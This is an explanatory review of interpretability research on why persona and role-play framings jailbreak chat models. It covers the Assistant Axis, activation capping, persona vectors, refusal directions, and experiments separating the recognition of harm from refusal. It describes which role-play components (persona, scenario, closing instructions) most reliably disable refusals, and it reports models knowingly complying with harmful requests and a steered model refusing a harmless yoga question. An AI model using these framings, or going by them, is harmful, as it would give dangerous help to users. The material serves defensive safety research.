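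An experiment by Wang and colleagues fairly directly checks the idea that training examples act as evidence. They found an internal feature for a toxic character and artificially increased it in the original GPT-4o, before any further training. The model then predicted all of their incorrect-advice datasets better and almost all of the correct-advice datasets worse, so a toxic character is the better hypothesis about who wrote the incorrect advice. The account also implies that a base model already holds the ingredients of the Assistant, which *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss* (2026) takes up as a way to test the account.

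The same reasoning implies that bad behavior need not be evidence of a bad character if it has an innocent explanation. If developers train a model on insecure code but change the prompts so that the user explicitly asks for insecure code, the model does not become broadly misaligned. Marks and colleagues compare this to a child who learns to act, rather than to bully, by playing a bully in a school play.

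Opposite day is an explanation of this kind. Once a user has announced the game, an honest, cooperative Assistant would give false answers, so a false answer should barely change how likely each character is to be the speaker. The persona selection model therefore predicts that a pure reversal game leaves the character mostly unchanged, so persona selection cannot fully explain how such games reverse answers.

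An evil-twin prompt also openly asks for a performance, so there are two possible explanations. The villain may have replaced the Assistant, or the Assistant may still be there and willing to act any part. The distinction makes no difference to someone who wanted the poisoner's recipe, but there might be a difference inside the model, which would affect what happens when the user ends the game.

### The odds, worked through

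In the Bayesian form of the account, the posterior odds are the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other.

Suppose, using invented numbers throughout, that training has made the Assistant 1,000 times more probable than a villain as the speaker at the start of a conversation. A large lead is realistic, since *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) points out that the distribution over characters is far from uniform and that the Assistant has a distinct place in the model's internal states. Suppose also that an evil-twin framing is 200 times more likely to come before a villain's reply than before one of the Assistant's, and that the villain is 4 times more likely than the Assistant to give each in-character reply.

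| What the conversation contains | Odds, villain to Assistant | Probability of the villain |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary opening | 1 to 1,000 | 0.1% |
| The framing | 1 to 5 | 17% |
| The framing and one reply in character | 4 to 5 | 44% |
| The framing and two replies in character | 16 to 5 | 76% |
| The framing and three replies in character | 64 to 5 | 93% |

With the framing alone, the Assistant is still the more likely speaker. The model's own replies then shift the odds toward the other character, because each reply becomes part of the text the model reads next. A reply can also shift the odds toward the Assistant. If the first reply is a refusal in the Assistant's voice, and a refusal is 4 times as likely from the Assistant as from the other character, the odds that the other character is speaking fall from 1:5 to 1:20.

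More safety training corresponds to lower prior odds for the villain. If those odds are 1 to 100,000, the same framing raises them only to 1 to 500, and the villain becomes the more likely speaker after five replies in character instead of two, so the training delays the change but doesn't prevent it. For opposite day, the likelihood ratio is close to 1, so the villain's probability stays near 0.1% even though every answer is reversed.

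### A version fitted to real models

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, fitted a formula of this type to Llama 3.1 8B and checked it on two other small models. They used five sets of 1,000 statements, each written for one personality: psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism and two varieties of moral nihilism. They asked the model whether it would say each statement. The answer that matched the personality was "yes" for half the statements and "no" for the other half, so a general tendency to agree would not be mistaken for the personality. The prompt included up to 128 earlier questions answered in character, and the researchers also steered the model's activations along a direction for the personality.

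Taking logarithms turns the multiplication of odds into addition, and their formula is

log odds of the character = *b* + γ*N*^(1−α) + *a m*

Here *b* is the log of the prior odds, *N* is the number of examples in the prompt, and *m* is the strength of the steering. The constants γ and *a* weight the examples and the steering. Because the exponent is below 1, each example adds less than the one before, unlike the constant factor of 4 in the table. Steering adds the same amount whatever the prompt contains, so it acts like a change to the prior.

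The character becomes more likely than not once the log odds pass zero. With invented values of *b* = −6, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, the log odds reach zero at 36 examples, because the square root of 36 offsets the −6. Steering that adds 2 to the log odds lowers the number to 16. Modest steering can therefore more than halve the number of examples a prompt needs, and a model near this threshold can change its behaviour abruptly.

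For steering strengths not used in the fitting, the correlation between predicted and observed probabilities was 0.98, averaged over the five personalities. The correlation between the predicted and observed number of examples at the crossover was 0.97. These are very good fits, but a formula with four adjustable constants can fit many S-shaped curves, and this one describes averages over many prompts better than single replies.

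However, this result is equally compatible with the view that framings change the character and the view that they supply a rule. Bigelow and colleagues also tested a task that involved no personality, in which the labels for positive, neutral and negative sentences were swapped and the model had to work out the new labelling from examples. The results were similar. The formula tracks the probability of a hidden concept, which may be a psychopath or just a rule for swapping labels. Choosing between the two views requires measurements of the character itself.

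### The Assistant Axis

The most direct measurements come from Lu and colleagues, who studied Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They used 275 roles, such as consultant and ghost, and had another model write five prompts to set up each one. Each model studied answered 240 questions under every prompt, giving 1,200 replies per role. A judge model separated replies that fully took on the role from those that still mentioned being an AI, and the researchers averaged the models' internal states separately for each kind.

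They then looked for the main dimensions along which these averages differ. Depending on the model, 4 to 19 dimensions captured 70% of the variation, which is very few for vectors with thousands of entries. The largest dimension was nearly the same in all three models, with evaluators, reviewers and consultants at one end and bards, ghosts and tricksters at the other. The default Assistant was only 3% of the way in from the extreme on this dimension, but somewhere in the middle on the next nine. The Assistant Axis, which they computed separately, pointed in much the same direction as the largest dimension.

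Some of this structure exists before post-training. Adding the axis to base models made them more likely to complete "My job is to" by describing the work of a therapist or consultant. This supports the idea that developers select and refine an existing type of character.

The researchers tested whether the axis affects behaviour by steering models away from the Assistant end while asking them to play ordinary professionals. Unsteered Qwen, told it was an economist, still said Alibaba had developed it. With some steering, it said it was born in São Paulo. Strong steering made Llama and Gemma write in mystical, theatrical prose.

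They then tested persona jailbreaks, using 1,100 persona-question pairs from a published dataset covering 44 categories of harm. With the personas, 65.3% to 88.5% of replies were harmful, depending on the model. Without them, 0.5% to 4.5% of replies to the same questions were harmful. The persona clearly has a large effect, though part of the gap may arise because it changes what a question means. For example, one question asks how to disrupt businesses that damage the environment. An assistant can answer by suggesting a boycott, but when the persona is a self-declared extremist, the question implies sabotage.

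Steering towards the Assistant substantially lowered the rate of harmful replies, while steering away from it raised the rate slightly. When steered towards the Assistant, the models mostly kept answering and gave harmless advice, though refusals rose slightly in some models. We would expect this if the steering changed which character was answering and did not simply switch refusal on, although *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) places refusal itself downstream of persona.

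### Capping the drift

Steering pushes every state, including those that were already normal. Lu and colleagues therefore designed a correction that acts only when the model has moved too far from the Assistant, and called it activation capping. If *v* is the unit vector for the Assistant Axis and τ is the lowest projection allowed, the correction replaces the state *h* with

*h* − min(*h*·*v* − τ, 0) *v*

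Suppose τ is 5. A state with a projection of 7 gives min(2, 0) = 0 and stays the same. A state with a projection of 2 gives min(−3, 0) = −3, so the correction adds three units of *v* and raises the projection to 5. Like ablation, capping leaves everything at right angles to the axis unchanged, but it never produces a projection outside the normal range.

The researchers set τ at the 25th percentile of projections over 912,000 replies by the Assistant and the various roles, which is close to the Assistant's own average. One layer was not enough, and the best results came from using 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80, in the middle to late part of each model. Harmful replies to the persona jailbreaks fell by nearly 60%, with no loss on tests of instruction-following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. The researchers chose these settings by their scores on the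 same kinds of test, so the 60% figure may be slightly too high.

This is the best causal evidence for the view. Holding the model near the Assistant, without changing the prompt, prevents more than half of the harmful replies. But a 60% cut from the original rates would still leave about a quarter to a third of replies harmful, many times the rate for the plain questions. Unless the cap was too weak, the persona must also act through something that the axis doesn't capture.

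The experiment also covers only one of the three families of framing. Lu and colleagues applied the cap to persona prompts and drifting conversations, not to opposite day or an inverted planet. *Many Are My Names* offers a hint that the cap might work on invented worlds too. It steered internal features that separate the Assistant from narrative text while the model had a persona prompt, and this moved the model between the Assistant and role-played characters, even when the feature had hardly been active in the Assistant setting. A model may partly reuse the same machinery to distinguish the Assistant from a story and from a part it is playing. If so, a framing that only describes a fictional place could also shift the speaker.

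### Angels and demons

The main objection is that leaving the Assistant is not the same as reversing it. Lu and colleagues tested how distance from the Assistant relates to harm in two-turn conversations with Qwen. The first turn gave the model one of the 275 roles and a harmless question, and they recorded the reply's position on the axis. The second turn asked one of 440 harmful questions. The further the first reply was from the Assistant, the more often the second was harmful. The correlations were moderate, between 0.39 and 0.52, so distance accounts for roughly 15 to 27% of the variation.

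The rest might come from the role's values. The angel and demon roles lie at a similar distance from the Assistant, since both are supernatural beings who speak in a grand style. Only the demon has reversed values, and it gives harmful replies more often. A model that inverts the Assistant along this axis becomes a mystic or a ghost rather than an evil twin, which also suggests that being unlike the Assistant is different from having reversed values.

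However, states near the Assistant end very rarely led to harmful replies, so leaving the Assistant may be close to necessary for harm, even though it isn't sufficient. The researchers interpret leaving the Assistant as making it possible for the model to take on harmful traits. A framing would then have to move the model away from the Assistant and also get it to a character who will do the harm. Evil-twin prompts do both at once. If this view is right, something inside the model should also distinguish the demon from the angel.

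### A direction for evil

Persona vectors are one candidate. *Persona Matters* (2026) describes the standard method. The researcher writes one set of prompts that encourages a trait and another that encourages its opposite, then asks the model the same 20 questions under both sets. A judge model scores every reply from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence, and the researcher discards replies that score below 50 on either measure. The vector is the difference of means between the two remaining sets of replies.

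Such a vector runs from good to evil because the researcher subtracted one from the other, so it doesn't show that the model treats them as exact opposites. *PERSONA* (2026), a study of ordinary personality, extracts ten vectors for five dimensions, one for each pole, so "careless" has its own vector instead of reusing the one for "dependable" with the sign changed. If opposite traits differed only by a flipped sign, as in Nardo's account, half of those vectors would be redundant.

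Training and prompting appear to shift a model along the same persona vectors. Marks and colleagues report that Chen and colleagues, who introduced the method in 2025, found this effect for training data, system prompts and examples in the conversation. The vector for "evil" broke down into finer features for psychological manipulation, insults and conspiracy theories, so one trait can combine several kinds of bad behaviour, as a stock villain does.

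The method works only if the model will produce examples of the trait. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026) tested 53 traits, from a clinician's empathy to an agent's resourcefulness, in Qwen3-8B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. The method failed for "evil" in gpt-oss-20b because the model refused to write any positive examples when the word "evil" appeared in its system prompt, which left the researchers with nothing to subtract from. Qwen3-8B did not have this problem.

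Despite this result, a second experiment suggests that the model probably does have a state for evil. Zeng and colleagues extracted the vector from a third-party version of gpt-oss-20b fine-tuned to be amoral, then added it to the unmodified model. The unmodified model's average score for evil rose as high as 61.6 out of 100. The spread was 44 points, so most replies must have scored near one end of the scale or the other. Some of the remaining refusals appeared in the model's written reasoning, which flagged that it was heading towards harmful content and then changed course.

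The safety training had therefore blocked the usual method, prompting for an evil character, without removing the states behind that character. The researchers didn't compare the vector with random vectors of the same size, so general disruption could explain some of the effect, though it seems unlikely to produce coherent villainy. The failure also seems to depend on how a model has been trained. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found "evil" the easiest persona to steer.

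### A reusable villain

A persona vector depends on the examples that the researcher chose. Wang and colleagues looked for a villainous persona without specifying one in advance. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the internal states of GPT-4o's base model as it read ordinary documents. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks each state into a few active features from a large dictionary, which here contained 2.1 million. They then compared GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning on bad advice. They took the thousand features whose activation had increased the most and tested each one by steering the model with it.

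One feature, which the researchers named "toxic persona", controlled misalignment more strongly than any other. In pre-training documents, it is most active on quotations from morally questionable people. Increasing it in the original GPT-4o made the model answer in the style of a comically evil character, and the misalignment subsided when the researchers decreased it in the misaligned models.

The feature responds to prompts as well as to training. The researchers took 15,000 jailbreak prompts from the collection that Shen and colleagues gathered online and had a model pick out those that describe a transgressive persona in detail. The feature's peak activity was higher for a randomly chosen persona jailbreak than for a randomly chosen ordinary instruction 96% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. When the comparison was with jailbreaks that lacked such a persona, the figure was 93%.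 The feature therefore does not simply detect jailbreaks, and it is active when a prompt describes a villain even in a model that nobody has fine-tuned to behave badly.

The villain seems to come from text about villains. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) ran a similar search in four open-weight models. They found that harmful fine-tuning strengthened features for jailbreak personas, sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and weakened features for the Assistant's identity. When they searched a million web documents for the sources of the features that drove the behaviour, they repeatedly found stories about villainous characters and domination. This supports Nardo's emphasis on fiction, but it doesn't show that descriptions of the hero bring out the villain.

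Playing a villain doesn't make a model reverse everything. Steering with the toxic persona feature made GPT-4o recommend more illegal acts but didn't make it wrong about facts more often. Steering with other features did, including one for sarcasm and satire. Lampinen and colleagues, however, found shifts in how models represent facts during role-play. One of the strongest features in the study by Wang and colleagues responds to sarcastic bad advice, and the paper includes three of the conversations that activate it most. In two of them the chatbot gives opposite answers, and in one of those it follows the rules of a game and explains what makes a bad password. Three conversations are only anecdotal evidence, but they suggest that the model may represent opposite day more like sarcasm than villainy. The sarcastic-advice and toxic persona features are distinct, though more alike than random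 pairs.

The evidence on evil twins lacks an intervention during the jailbreak itself. Wang and colleagues measured the toxic persona feature in models reading jailbreak prompts, but they suppressed it only in models that fine-tuning had already made malicious, not in an unmodified model answering a jailbreak prompt. If such a model still gave harmful answers with the feature suppressed, the feature would represent the villain in the prompt without causing the model to comply.

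## Second view: harm is recognised but no longer triggers refusal

A model might recognise that a request is harmful, just as it would without the framing, and still answer because the prompt has stopped that recognition from triggering a refusal. It may also represent the villain in the prompt, but it wouldn't need that representation to comply. If so, the evil twin, opposite mode and the planet where cruelty is a virtue all disable refusal in the same way, and the story around the request matters much less than its effect on the model's state just before the answer begins.

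Researchers can test this view by comparing the model's activations on harmful and harmless requests, both at the request tokens and at the answer-start tokens. If it is right, a framing should leave the difference between the two kinds of request about the same at the request tokens but shrink it at the answer-start tokens. Restoring the difference there should bring the refusals back, even though the prompt still describes a villain.

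This view explains only jailbreaks. A model would never have refused an opposite-day question about planets, so a broken link between harm and refusal can't explain why it would claim that the Earth is larger than the sun.

### From one refusal direction to several

In 2024, Arditi and colleagues studied 13 open chat models with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters, and found one direction in each that seemed to control refusal. The unmodified models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests, and ablating the direction stopped most of those refusals. Adding the direction made the models refuse harmless requests. For example, Gemma 7B refused a request for three health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga can be dangerous.

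In the yoga reply, the added direction may have made the model treat yoga as harmful, or it may have forced a refusal that the model then made up a reason for.

The same work gives a good reason to think that a framing doesn't need its story to prevent refusal. Arditi and colleagues studied adversarial suffixes, which are strings of text, often gibberish, that an algorithm finds by search and appends to a request. They found that these suffixes keep the refusal direction from reaching the tokens where the answer begins, even though they contain no character, setting or game. A framing might work the same way, without its plot contributing to the effect.

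However, the model could still refuse without the direction. The researchers permanently ablated the direction in the largest Llama 2 model and tested it on a standard set of harmful requests. The model's default system prompt (the standing instructions that come before a conversation) tells it to avoid harmful content. The edited model complied with 62.9% of the requests without this prompt and 4.4% with it. They suspect that the model had lost its trained refusals but could still follow an instruction not to do harm.

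Later work found more than one refusal direction. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) used a search algorithm, rather than subtracting averages, to find directions that control refusal and change as little else as possible. On seven models, ablating the older difference-of-means direction lowered scores on a truthfulness test by 3 to 8 points. The new directions reduced that loss by about 40% on average, so the older direction had evidently picked up something besides refusal.

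The search also found whole regions in which every direction controls refusal, which Wollschläger and colleagues call cones. A two-dimensional cone consists of every mixture of two refusal directions at right angles in which neither has a negative weight. The researchers found cones of up to five dimensions in the models they tested.

A cone could still be a single mechanism that responds to several inputs. Even directions at right angles can interact, since later layers may turn a change along one into a change along the other. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore applied a stricter test, counting two directions as independent only if intervening on either leaves the other unaffected throughout the model. They found several refusal directions that passed, and conclude that distinct mechanisms drive refusal. *Exploring the multi-dimensional refusal subspace in reasoning models* likewise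 reports that ablating one direction no longer works on many recent models, but ablating several does.

These findings complicate the idea of a broken link between recognising harm and refusing. If a model has several partly independent ways of refusing, a framing has to weaken enough of them to succeed, and two framings could succeed by weakening different ones. A low projection on a single refusal direction would then be only partial evidence that a framing has weakened refusal.

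### Harmfulness at the request, refusal after it

A model must represent harm and refusal separately for a framing to stop it from refusing requests it still recognises as harmful. The two representations are hard to tell apart in ordinary use, because models refuse most harmful requests and answer most harmless ones.

Zhao and colleagues therefore collected the exceptions, which were harmful requests that a model had answered and harmless ones that it had refused, all phrased plainly. They used versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2. For comparison, they took harmful requests that the model refused and harmless requests that it answered, and found the centre of each group's internal states. They then checked which centre the exceptions' internal states were closer to.

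At the last token of the request, the exceptions grouped by content, so a harmful request that the model went on to answer still lay closer to the other harmful requests. At the last template token before the answer, they grouped by behaviour, and the same request lay closer to the harmless ones. Zhao and colleagues also checked the neighbouring tokens, and the last request token was the only one where both kinds of exception grouped by content in all three models.

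They point out that the second result could also mean the model had misjudged the exceptions by the time it reached the last token. The states there would then still reflect its judgement of harmfulness, but that judgement would be mistaken. Token position alone can't rule this out.

The two positions give two directions. The harmfulness direction runs from the centre of the harmless requests to the centre of the harmful ones at the last request token, and the refusal direction comes from the last template token. In Llama 2, Zhao and colleagues report a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 between them, where 1 means the directions coincide and 0 means they are at right angles. The harmfulness direction also varies across categories of risk, while the refusal direction is more consistent. This could explain why one framing often works for many kinds of request. A framing that interferes close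 to refusal would affect every category at once, whereas one that makes the model misjudge harm might have to be different for poisons than for fraud.

Zhao and colleagues then looked at jailbreaks that used adversarial suffixes, persuasion or prompt templates. All of them lowered the refusal reading, but the harmfulness reading stayed high for only some. The researchers also used the state at the last request token as a detector of unsafe requests. On persuasion jailbreaks that had worked on Qwen2, this detector was right 75% of the time, while Llama Guard 3, a separate model that Meta trained to spot unsafe content, was right 17.8% of the time. This suggests that Qwen2 usually still represented these requests as harmful, even though it complied. But the detector missed a quarter of the prompts, and in those cases the model may have failed to recognise the harm.

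Training can also separate recognising harm from refusing. When the researchers fine-tuned models to accept harmful instructions, the models stopped refusing, but the harmfulness reading stayed largely unchanged.

### Reply inversion

Steering along either direction makes a model refuse harmless requests, so refusals alone can't show what each direction represents. Zhao and colleagues therefore needed a task in which judging a request harmful would produce different words from refusing it.

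Zhao and colleagues put each request inside a prompt that asks "Could this user prompt cause harm?" and tells the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. This reverses the usual pairing, in which "Certainly" begins a helpful answer and "No" begins a refusal. Their presentation illustrates the results with a cake and a bomb.

| The user wants to make | Answer without steering | After steering along the harmfulness direction | After adding the refusal direction |
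|---|---|---|---|
| A cake | "No" | "Certainly" (direction added) | "No" |
| A bomb | "Certainly" | "No" (direction subtracted) | "No" |

In this test, adding the harmfulness direction changed the model's answer about the cake from "No" to a word that normally begins a helpful reply. If the direction merely triggered refusals, the model should have kept answering "No". The switch makes sense only if the direction changed how the model judged the request.

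The refusal direction is harder to interpret. Zhao and colleagues take the unchanged "No" about the cake as a sign that the model still considers cakes harmless. But adding the same direction also produces "No" about the bomb, which in this task means that bombs are safe. The direction seems to push the model towards words of refusal whatever they mean in context, so the "No" about the cake doesn't show whether the model's judgement of cakes has changed.

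The result also depends on the fixed answers. In a reply to a reader, a co-author wrote that refusal steering has mixed effects without them. The model sometimes ignores the question and declines, and sometimes still answers with something like "No".

Zhao and colleagues provide good evidence that models represent harmfulness separately from refusal, and weaker evidence that jailbreaks exploit this separation. The best evidence on role-play comes from a later study that tested the same requests inside and outside a story.

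### The same requests with and without a role-play

Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, took 920 harmful requests from two public collections, AdvBench and HarmBench, and wrote a benign counterpart for each with the same topic, grammatical form and type of output but without the harmful goal. This matching removes much of the difference in subject and style that confounds comparisons of harmful and harmless requests in a typical experiment.

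They then put both requests in each pair into four role-plays: an academic threat analysis, a military intelligence briefing, a red-team exercise (an authorised simulated attack) and a historical case study. Each role-play gives the model a professional persona, places the request in a scenario, and ends with instructions on the task and answer format. The table shows how often the models refused the harmful requests, averaged over the role-plays.

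| Model | AdvBench, plain | AdvBench, in role-play | HarmBench, plain | HarmBench, in role-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.9% | 5.9% | 54.2% | 10.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 52.7% | 4.2% | 41.0% | 5.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 96.5% | 5.7% | 49.5% | 4.8% |
| Qwen3 14B | 99.4% | 0.0% | 69.8% | 0.0% |

Refusal rates fell from between 41.0% and 99.4% to between 0% and 10.4%. Some of the starting rates are probably low because of the scoring method. For three of the models, the researchers identified refusals by matching phrases, which gave Gemma a refusal rate of 52.7% on plain AdvBench requests. In a separate run on about half of those requests, a judge model read the replies and put the rate at 98.8%. Gemma's real drop is therefore probably larger than the one in the table.

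The academic role-play removed almost every refusal in all four models. The historical role-play was the weakest, and Qwen2.5 still refused 17.3% of AdvBench requests under it.

### Measuring what survives

The next step was to find out where in the prompt the difference between harmful and benign requests disappears. For a given group of requests, layer and stretch of tokens, let *p* be the average state on the plain harmful requests minus the average state on their plain benign counterparts. Let *w* be the same difference when both are inside the role-play. The score is

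(*w*·*p*) / (*p*·*p*)

which projects the role-play contrast on the plain contrast and divides by the squared length of the plain one. A score of 1 means that the role-play left the contrast at full strength along its original direction, and 0 means that nothing remains along that direction.

In an invented example with two numbers per state, *p* = (4, 2) and *w* = (3, 2) at the request tokens. Then *w*·*p* = 12 + 4 = 16 and *p*·*p* = 16 + 4 = 20, so the score is 16/20 = 0.8. At the answer-start tokens, *p* = (6, 8) and *w* = (2, 0). Now *w*·*p* = 12 and *p*·*p* = 100, so the score is 0.12. The contrast's length falls from 10 in *p* to 2 in *w*, which alone would give a score of 0.2. The contrast also changes direction, which lowers the score to 0.12.

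The invented scores are close to the real ones. Chowdhury and colleagues took AdvBench requests that a model refused when plain but not in role-play, and averaged the scores over the last quarter of the layers. Three of the four models, Llama 3.1, Gemma and Qwen2.5, scored 0.75 to 0.80 at the request and 0.09 to 0.14 at the answer start. On HarmBench they scored 0.79 to 0.85 and 0.17 to 0.25. The contrast also shrank, and it did so more consistently across models than the scores fell. In all four models, the AdvBench contrast at the answer start shrank to between 17% and 29% of its length in the plain version, while the contrast at the request kept at least 88%.

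This result is what one would expect if the model still recognises harm but no longer acts on it. However, the design makes the evidence look somewhat stronger than it is. The closing instructions come after the request, so they could not have lowered the score at the request. Only the persona and the part of the scenario before the request could have done so.

The low score at the answer start also partly reflects whether the model is about to refuse. Outside the role-play, the model is about to refuse the harmful request and answer the benign one, whereas in a successful role-play it is about to answer both. If the answer-start state reflects what the model is going to do, as Zhao and colleagues found, the contrast between harmful and benign requests at that point has to shrink whenever any kind of jailbreak works.

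On AdvBench, the requests that the models still refused inside the role-plays scored 0.26 to 0.30 at the answer start, two to three times as high as those they no longer refused but still far below 1. So the role-play had removed most of the contrast even when it failed as a jailbreak, and the models could refuse with less than a third of it left. Role-play seems to weaken the contrast rather than eliminate it, with refusal stopping once the contrast falls below some threshold. Some role-plays left only a handful of refusals, but the gap persisted when the researchers excluded those with fewer than 20.

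### Putting the contrast back

Chowdhury and colleagues then tried to restore the contrast without changing the role-play prompt. They added the missing part, *p* − *w*, to the model's states at the answer-start tokens in one layer. In the invented example, this means adding (6, 8) − (2, 0) = (4, 8) to each harmful request's state, which brings the average difference from the benign requests back to (6, 8). In the real experiments, they also tried larger and smaller multiples of *p* − *w*.

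They applied the repair only to requests that the model had stopped refusing inside the role-play, so the refusal rate started at zero. In Llama 3.1, it rose to 100% for all four role-plays on both sets of requests. On AdvBench, the best settings raised the rate to between 92% and 100% in Gemma and between 71% and 100% in Qwen2.5. In Qwen3, the repair restored nearly every refusal in the historical and red-team role-plays but had almost no effect in the military one.

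The researchers also weakened the plain contrast in plain harmful requests. At the best settings, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 then failed to refuse about 90% of the time or more. These settings used at least twice the strength needed to remove the contrast, so they reversed it. Qwen3's refusals on AdvBench fell by only 6.4 percentage points. Adding a contrast can therefore make Qwen3 refuse even though the model mostly doesn't need that contrast to refuse, as one would expect if it has several refusal directions.

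The repair is strong evidence that the states at the start of the answer influence refusal. The figures are optimistic, though, because the researchers tested each edit on the same requests they used to build it, then reported the best combination of layer and strength. They call this part of the study exploratory.

It is less clear that the repair restores the link between recognising harm and refusing. An edit that did so would make the model refuse because the request is harmful, but the repair adds the same vector to every harmful request, regardless of its content. A vector that simply induces refusal would produce the same results. Applying the edit to benign requests inside the same role-play would distinguish the two explanations, but Chowdhury and colleagues ran this test only on a related set of edits, which target the separate parts of a role-play.

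### Persona, scenario and closing instructions

They divided each role-play into the persona, the scenario around the request and the closing instructions, and tested all eight combinations. The figures below are averages across Llama 3.1, Gemma and Qwen2.5, both sets of requests and all four role-plays. A judge model scored the replies, some of which were neither refusals nor harmful.

| Parts of the role-play present | Refusals | Harmful replies |
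|---|---|---|
| None | 78.0% | 13.9% |
| Persona | 73.3% | 17.7% |
| Scenario | 64.0% | 19.3% |
| Closing instructions | 64.6% | 26.4% |
| Persona and scenario | 23.6% | 50.5% |
| Persona and closing instructions | 40.3% | 50.9% |
| Scenario and closing instructions | 23.7% | 65.8% |
| All three | 4.4% | 80.2% |

No part of the role-play has much effect alone. If the separate effects were just added together, the full role-play would produce harmful replies about 35% of the time, less than half the actual rate. Testing framings one part at a time can therefore make a part look harmless when it matters a great deal in combination.

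A character-based explanation depends most on the persona, yet the models gave harmful replies 65.8% of the time without it. This suggests that the story works through something other than the character, though a scenario and instructions for writing up an operation may imply a character that the prompt never names. With Qwen3 included, adding the persona to the other two parts raised harmful replies by 12.4 points, but the judge marked about 16% of all its labels in this test as uncertain. In the worst case, those labels and the replies it classed as neither harmful nor a refusal could turn the persona's effect negative, while the effects of the scenario and the closing instructions would stay positive.

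These results also weaken the view that the story hardly matters. Removing any one part of the full role-play lowered harmful replies by 14 to 30 points, so the details affect the result even if they all act on the same states.

A lower refusal rate also doesn't necessarily mean more compliance. The models refused about as often with the persona and scenario as with the scenario and closing instructions, but the first combination produced far fewer harmful replies. The closing instructions require a detailed, structured answer, and may partly work by turning vague replies into usable ones.

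### Refusals of benign requests

Chowdhury and colleagues tested whether the parts act through the answer-start states. They left a given part in the prompt but shifted those states towards their average for prompts without it. They computed the shifts on one set of AdvBench requests and tested them on 258 others, in the military and red-team role-plays. With no persona, cancelling the scenario in this way reduced harmful replies by 71.7 percentage points in Gemma, 54.5 in Llama 3.1, 36.5 in Qwen2.5 and 13.2 in Qwen3. Cancelling the closing instructions reduced them by 11 to 35 points. When the prompt included the persona, the effects were less consistent, and some were close to zero.

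The same scenario edit also raised refusals of benign requests, by 33.5 points in Llama 3.1 and 87.4 points in Gemma. In Gemma's military role-play, refusals of benign requests rose from 1.6% to nearly 100%. An edit that restored the link between recognising harm and refusing should not have affected these requests. In Gemma at least, the edit seems to have made the model refuse nearly everything.

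The benign requests were an imperfect control, however. When Llama received them inside the red-team scenario with its closing instructions, the judge classed 31.4% of the replies as harmful and only 14.3% as useful. The role-play may be leading Llama to include attack details in its replies to benign requests, or the judge may be mistaking defensive advice for harmful content. Chowdhury and colleagues can't tell which. If the role-play is eliciting attack details, some of the extra refusals were reasonable.

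A more precise intervention in Llama 3.1 provides stronger evidence for this view. Each layer's attention component contains parallel units called heads. The researchers ran each request with and without the scenario, then replaced the outputs of three heads in one layer of the scenario run with their outputs from the run without it. Harmful replies fell by 56.2 points (95% interval 49.6 to 62.6), while refusals of benign requests rose by only 0.4 points. Replacing the outputs of random groups of other heads did not reproduce the reduction.

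This edit can be selective because it restores each request's own earlier outputs instead of pushing every request towards refusal. For a benign request, those outputs led to an answer, and for a harmful one they more often led to a refusal. Those heads therefore seem to carry something that depends on both the request and the scenario, as a link between harm and refusal would have to. The small change in refusals doesn't show that the edit preserves useful answers, because the replies to benign requests were already poor.

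The researchers could not establish what the heads do. One hypothesis was that they distinguish carrying out an activity from analysing it. Moving head outputs from "carry out" prompts into "analyse" prompts cut the rate of harmful replies by 44 to 59 points. But moving them between two differently worded "analyse" prompts also changed the rate, down by 12.5 points in one case and up by 25 in another, so the heads respond to wording as well. The researchers also searched for later components that these heads depend on, but found none that did better than the controls. Chowdhury and colleagues therefore claim only that the heads influence refusal, not that they have identified a pathway from harm to refusal.

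### Stating the risk and complying anyway

The reasoning that some models write out before they answer shows a pattern similar to the internal readings. Qin, Lian and colleagues (2026), cited by Chowdhury and colleagues, found in *Knowing-but-doing* that models in role-play can comply with harmful requests even when their reasoning acknowledges the safety risk. Qin and colleagues describe the problem as moral disengagement, a psychological term for the ways people exempt their own conduct from standards they still hold.

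Reasoning did little to protect Qwen3 either. With written reasoning on, it gave harmful replies to 91.1% of AdvBench requests and 87.9% of HarmBench requests in role-play, compared with 97.4% and 87.5% without it. The contrast between harmful and benign requests was again strong at the request and weak at the start of the answer, which in this mode comes before the reasoning. The model could therefore still have refused after the contrast weakened, but it rarely did.

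A model that states a risk and then complies has clearly recognised the risk. This is also consistent with the view that the framing makes the model play another character. A poisoner in a novel knows that poison kills, and a model has to represent that knowledge to write the poisoner well. Both views therefore predict a strong harmfulness reading at the request.

The two views differ over what a correction should restore. If the framing stops recognised harm from triggering refusal, reversing that should bring back refusals, as the repair by Chowdhury and colleagues did. If the framing replaces the Assistant, bringing the Assistant back could instead produce a harmless answer. When Lu and colleagues steered models towards the Assistant, most kept answering but gave safe advice. Each experiment got the result its own view predicts, perhaps because each pushed models along a direction chosen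 to produce that result. A model that resumed its usual character would also refuse, and Chowdhury and colleagues did not measure whether their repaired models had moved back towards the Assistant.

### Role-plays with ordinary values

None of the four role-plays reverses a norm. The colonel, the analyst, the red-team operator and the historian all have respectable jobs, and none of their scenarios presents an attack as good. These prompts work by giving the model a legitimate-sounding reason to describe something harmful. An evil twin needs no such reason, and on an inverted planet the harmful act is supposed to be good. Either framing might weaken the model's recognition of harm more than a military briefing does.

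The comparison with plain requests was also flawed because, for Llama and the Qwen models, only the plain prompts included a short system message. The measured changes therefore combine the effects of adding the role-play and removing that message. The missing message is unlikely to explain the whole result, because Gemma's format doesn't allow system messages and Gemma showed the same pattern, with AdvBench scores of 0.80 at the request and 0.11 at the answer start.

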